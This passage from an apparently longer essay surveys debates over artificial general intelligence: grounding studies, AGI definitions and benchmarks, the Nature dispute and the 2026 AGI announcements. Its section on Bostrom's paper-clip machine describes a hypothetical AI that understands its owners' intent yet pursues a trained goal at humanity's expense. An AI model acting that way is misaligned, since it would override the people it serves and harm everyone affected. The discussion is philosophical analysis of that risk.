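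This is compatible with her agnosticism in March if she meant that language alone won't produce *humanlike* intelligence, since an intelligence unlike ours might not need a body. But some of the essay reads as a stronger claim about intelligence in general. The essay also conflates learning from more than language with having a body, though a system can learn from photographs and video without having one.

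Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of a word's meaning a model can learn from text. They asked four LLMs to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with human ratings. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six asked how much people experience what the word names through a particular sense, and five asked how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. Every word, from "flower" to "justice", could be rated for smell or for movements of the torso.

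The standard was how closely one person's ratings match another's. GPT-4 met it on all seven general scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. The other three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, met it on some of the general scales but on none of the sensory or movement scales.

GPT-4's developers trained it on images as well as text, but trained GPT-3.5 on text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. The figure was 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models differed in other ways too, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, but a general increase in ability would not obviously produce larger gains on vision-related scales. Training on images may therefore supply some of what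 text leaves out.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On a similar rating task, the best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.76, close to the estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers then asked the models what came to mind when they considered abstract nouns, and sorted the replies into types such as emotions, bodily experiences and associated words. On this task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states less often.

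Recent LLMs contain a good deal of information about how words relate to bodily and emotional experience, but they don't use it unprompted as people do. Asked about art, a person may think of a feeling of awe or a favourite concert, while an LLM may start with a related word. This difference is weak evidence of lower intelligence, because nobody has shown that starting with a related word makes a system worse at reasoning about art.

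A model can also close much of the rating gap without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. Its score on a measure of how similarly the model and people organise concepts by sense and movement rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. But when the researchers used training data in question-and-answer form, the model improved little at giving ratings, which suggests that the learning was tied to the form of the task.

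This counts against the view that only a creature with a body can learn how people connect words with bodily experience. It leaves open whether bodies were needed at some stage, since the people who supplied the ratings all had bodies. None of these three studies tested whether a model could use such knowledge to act in the physical world, where a body would be most likely to matter.

### The paper-clip machine

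Mitchell objected to Bostrom's paper-clip machine on the grounds that greater intelligence brings better insight into what others intend. In her view, a machine clever enough to convert the Earth into paper clips would also realise that nobody wanted it to.

This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that takes its instructions literally because it doesn't understand what its owner meant. It doesn't apply to a machine that understands exactly what its owner meant but keeps making paper clips because its training gave it that goal. Understanding a goal is different from sharing it. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent sense of what other people want in order to exploit them.

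The study of children and apes offers some support for this reply. Herrmann and colleagues trace the ability to understand others' goals partly to competition, where it helps an animal predict what a rival will do. If they are right, this ability did not evolve only to benefit others.

LeCun has his own reason for rejecting such fears. He said on the podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". That seems right, but if intelligence does not bring a desire for power, it may not bring concern for people either. The paper-clip machine could do harm without wanting power if its goal took no account of people.

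Mitchell could reply that caring about consequences is part of what makes people intelligent, so a machine that lacked it would never become clever enough to be so dangerous. The June essay suggests this argument. Most of the disagreement depends on whether caring about consequences is also part of intelligence in machines.

### Can AI improve itself?

Mitchell doubts that a machine could easily access its own software. This doubt is relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same.

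Her comparison with people and their brains is weak on the question of access, because engineers routinely copy software, change one part and test which version works better, which nobody can do with a brain. The comparison is stronger on the question of understanding, because a system that could read all of GPT-3's roughly 175 billion parameters still wouldn't know which to change. AI can also help build better AI without examining itself, by writing code and running experiments for its successor, much as a human engineer would.

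Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how far this has gone. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

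A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the remark to the Financial Times.

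Both accounts could be true. AI may do a large share of the work while progress stays steady, if each improvement takes more work than the last. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, when the lab was releasing new models quickly. The October report is stronger evidence on whether progress has sped up, because it rests on measurements.

In either account, AI is helping people build its successors rather than rewriting itself. The October figures support Mitchell's doubts about a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence, but they don't show that AI is held back by a lack of access to its own software, which is her reason for those doubts. If the index began to climb faster while people contributed to fewer of the changes, AI would be speeding up its own development without the access Mitchell thinks it would lack.

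## Does disagreement over its meaning make AGI an incoherent concept?

Mitchell left open whether AGI is a coherent concept. Critics of the term make at least four different complaints about it, often without distinguishing between them.

One complaint is that the term "AGI" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Another complaint is that "AGI" is ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, just as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. The term is ambiguous if the same machine can fit one meaning and not another. Neither vagueness nor ambiguity makes a word incoherent, since people use "bald" and "bank" every day without trouble.

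AGI would have a more serious problem than disagreement over its meaning if the term presupposed a property that doesn't exist. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist, and AGI would be similar if nothing in people or machines corresponded to general intelligence. It would be worse off, and incoherent in the strict sense, if its definition contradicted itself. "The largest whole number" is incoherent in this way, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one.

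The remaining complaint is that AGI is a bad goal for research. This would be true if researchers could do more good by aiming at something else, but a clear concept can also be a bad goal. For example, the meaning of "the tallest building in the world" is clear even though a city may have more useful things to build.

### Vague or ambiguous?

In June 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area as a driving destination that is clear from a distance but vague up close. Someone setting out from Chicago can drive the right way without knowing exactly where the region begins.

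This is a good defence against the charge of vagueness, and current systems do seem close enough for the boundary to matter. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could work independently for 12 hours when the required reliability was 50%, but for only 70 minutes when it was 80%. Neither Hassabis's definition nor OpenAI's specifies the required reliability, and any exact figure would be partly arbitrary.

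Irving's comparison doesn't help with ambiguity. Florida also has a Bay Area, around Tampa, and two drivers leaving Chicago for different Bay Areas would soon take different roads. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that people who say "AGI has arrived" and people who say "AGI is decades away" often cite overlapping evidence, which suggests that they don't all mean the same thing by "AGI".

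Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives a clear example of this disagreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first LLMs because they were general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models do. Agüera y Arcas is describing how many things a system can do and Bach how efficiently it learns, so both could be right about the same machine.

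In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart trace the variety of meanings to conflicting values. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that it both describes something and rates it as good, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. Some definitions centre on economic value. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, for example, proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Other definitions require physical tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Still others consider not only results but also humanlike processes, such as consciousness or learning the way a child does.

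They argue that the term is ambiguous and that researchers present choices about values as technical ones. They don't conclude that the term is meaningless, and they regard many of the choices as differences of emphasis. People also disagree about what good health is, but doctors still measure blood pressure. Values may also explain less than the three researchers think. Someone might leave physical tasks out of a definition of AGI because they study reasoning, not because they believe physical work matters less.

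### Making the term measurable

Researchers can remove an ambiguity by choosing one meaning and stating it. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separated how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" two decades earlier, was a co-author. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system is a "competent AGI" if it beats the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and evaluating its own work. An "expert AGI" beats 90% of skilled people. In a 2025 update, the team still put current systems at the lower "emerging" level.

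Percentiles make the boundary between levels sharper, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Blili-Hamelin and her or his colleagues' objection applies here: 

Morris and colleagues aimed to provide a neutral common language, but they left out physical tasks without explaining why and deliberately counted things that people value for reasons other than money.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. An AI can score up to 10 points on each ability, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

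| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models, although newer ones such as GPT-5.4 were already available.

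The choice of equal weights affects the score. GPT-5 would score 52% if storing long-term memories counted double, and 63% if it didn't count at all. But a system with full marks for every ability scores 100% under any weights, so the definition is more reliable for judging whether a machine has reached AGI than how far away it is. Full marks may also require more than the definition does, since few well-educated adults could answer both the sample question on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

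### Does general intelligence exist?

LeCun argues that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people. In March 2024, Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University and member of the AGI research community, translated Mitchell's essay into Chinese and replied to both it and LeCun's claim. In *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*, Xu (2024) conceded that the field lacked a clear and serious definition, but denied that the term therefore had no clear meaning. He explained that "general" means "general-purpose", and that researchers adopted the word to contrast with systems that handle a single domain. In his view, a general-purpose machine may rely on specialised knowledge and on the experience of having a body, and it is general because it can learn to master domains it has never encountered.

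Xu's account works well against the claim that the property doesn't exist, because people have general-purpose learning to some degree. The same person can take up plumbing and then law, for example. The account also contains no contradiction, because it doesn't require success at every possible problem. But it leaves AGI vague, since such learning comes in degrees.

Other parts of Xu's reply are weaker. He took Mitchell to mean that machines cannot have intelligence because it depends on a body, but she had reported only that many researchers doubt intelligence can be separated from the body. He also argued that the paper-clip scenario doesn't apply to AGI, because an AGI would have many goals, some of them in conflict, and would learn what they mean from its environment. This removes the danger only by definition, since a very capable machine with one fixed goal would be just as dangerous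 if it didn't qualify as AGI.

### Is AGI a bad goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart joined thirteen other researchers to write *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. The paper offers no definition of AGI. It describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus:** people share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
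- **Supercharging Bad Science:** poorly defined concepts make it hard to say what result would prove a claim wrong.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** researchers treat political, social or ethical choices as purely technical.
- **Goal Lottery:** incentives, circumstances or luck determine which goals researchers adopt.
- **Generality Debt:** researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it should do.
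- **Normalized Exclusion:** the people who set the goals leave out other disciplines and communities.

The illusion of consensus makes a disputed term seem settled. Companies, journalists and researchers use "AGI" so often that few of them ask whether they mean the same thing by it. The sixteen researchers don't regard disagreement as a fault in itself, since privacy and fairness are also contested and open argument about them can be useful. Stating a definition and acknowledging competing ones is enough to avoid the illusion, and they credit Morris and colleagues with having done so. The illusion is thus not much of a reason to stop pursuing AGI, though it is a reason to speak about it more carefully.

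The goal lottery is a better reason. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, then research counts as progress when it makes money, whether or not it is good science or good for society.

The paper recommends setting specific and varied goals, using a variety of approaches, and giving other disciplines and communities a larger role. If the field needs one unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". This aim is admirable, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree at least as much about what it involves.

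Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued in 2025 that the term "AGI" serves those who sell it. This is a reason to ask for evidence when a company announces AGI, but it doesn't show that the term lacks a meaning. The label "fat-free" helps sell yoghurt and still has a clear meaning.

### The dispute in Nature

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in Nature that current LLMs already have general intelligence. The argument of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, has five main premises:

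1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans have general intelligence. One can coherently deny this, but the four set that view aside.
3. General intelligence has no sharp boundary. People clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't.
4. We judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, so we should judge machines in the same way.
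5. LLMs behave well enough to qualify.

Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the three tiers of evidence they describe for the last premise. The lowest is adequate conversation of the kind the Turing test requires. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that leading LLMs have reached the lower two tiers. According to Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), people in one Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

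They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, goals of one's own or efficient learning. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is as good as one who needed a single year.

Philosophers raised objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. The commentary is inconsistent if controlling a body is a cognitive task, which its definition leaves unclear. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. His example shows that matching human answers isn't sufficient for intelligence,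 but it is a weaker objection to LLMs, which have solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody had stored.

Gary Marcus replied in Nature with two colleagues, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes two main objections, the first being that Chen and colleagues redefine AGI. The three argue that the term originally meant flexible, robust competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on standard tests are a weaker requirement.

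They support this history with the Legg–Hutter definition, which does require success in a wide range of environments. But it measures only the rewards an agent collects, not how the agent chooses its actions, so it is at least as behavioural as the Nature commentary. Chen and colleagues' definition is narrower than Minsky's, which called for a machine that could grease a car, but they didn't invent it. It is nearly the same as Hassabis's, which Mitchell quoted in 2024.

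The other charge is that they confuse performance with intelligence. Similar answers can come from very different processes. In one comparison, LLMs often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Marcus and his colleagues add that LLMs lack persistent goals and do worse when conditions differ slightly from the test. They discount AI's solutions to Erdős problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. Some of those problems, they point out, were merely obscure, although the unit distance problem was not.

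One way to tell whether the two sides disagree about facts or words is to drop the word "intelligence" and see whether they still disagree. Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, so the two sides agree on that fact. They disagree about whether a system without such goals can count as generally intelligent, which is a dispute about words.

Marcus and his colleagues expect models to become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and researchers can test that without deciding what intelligence is. If the models stayed reliable, one of the main objections to the Nature commentary would fail. If they didn't, the commentary's argument would need an explanation of why such failures matter less than the successes.

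The disagreement about processes is partly about facts and partly about words. Experiments can show how a model reaches an answer, but they can't establish whether a process very different from ours should be called general intelligence. The name still matters, because people may give a system more authority if they believe it is generally intelligent.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level concept.

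Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". He had already said so in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), when he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Fortune (2026) noted that his September post left this standard out. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web (2026). Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

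The AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Its evidence included these results:

| Test | What it involves | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
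| Imitation Game (Turing test) | Conversing like a human | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments | 62.7% with the standard setup, 99.9% with one adapted for OpenAI's models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
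| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 41.4% |

These results show considerable breadth, at least in work that can be done on a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned unfamiliar environments into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Yet ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score on the test wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI. The evidence for the two oldest tests in the table comes from Astra's predecessors. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

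The AGI Society also distinguished what Astra can do alone from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it.

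The comparison also covers ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. A machine could fail these tasks and still meet some definitions of AGI. Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.
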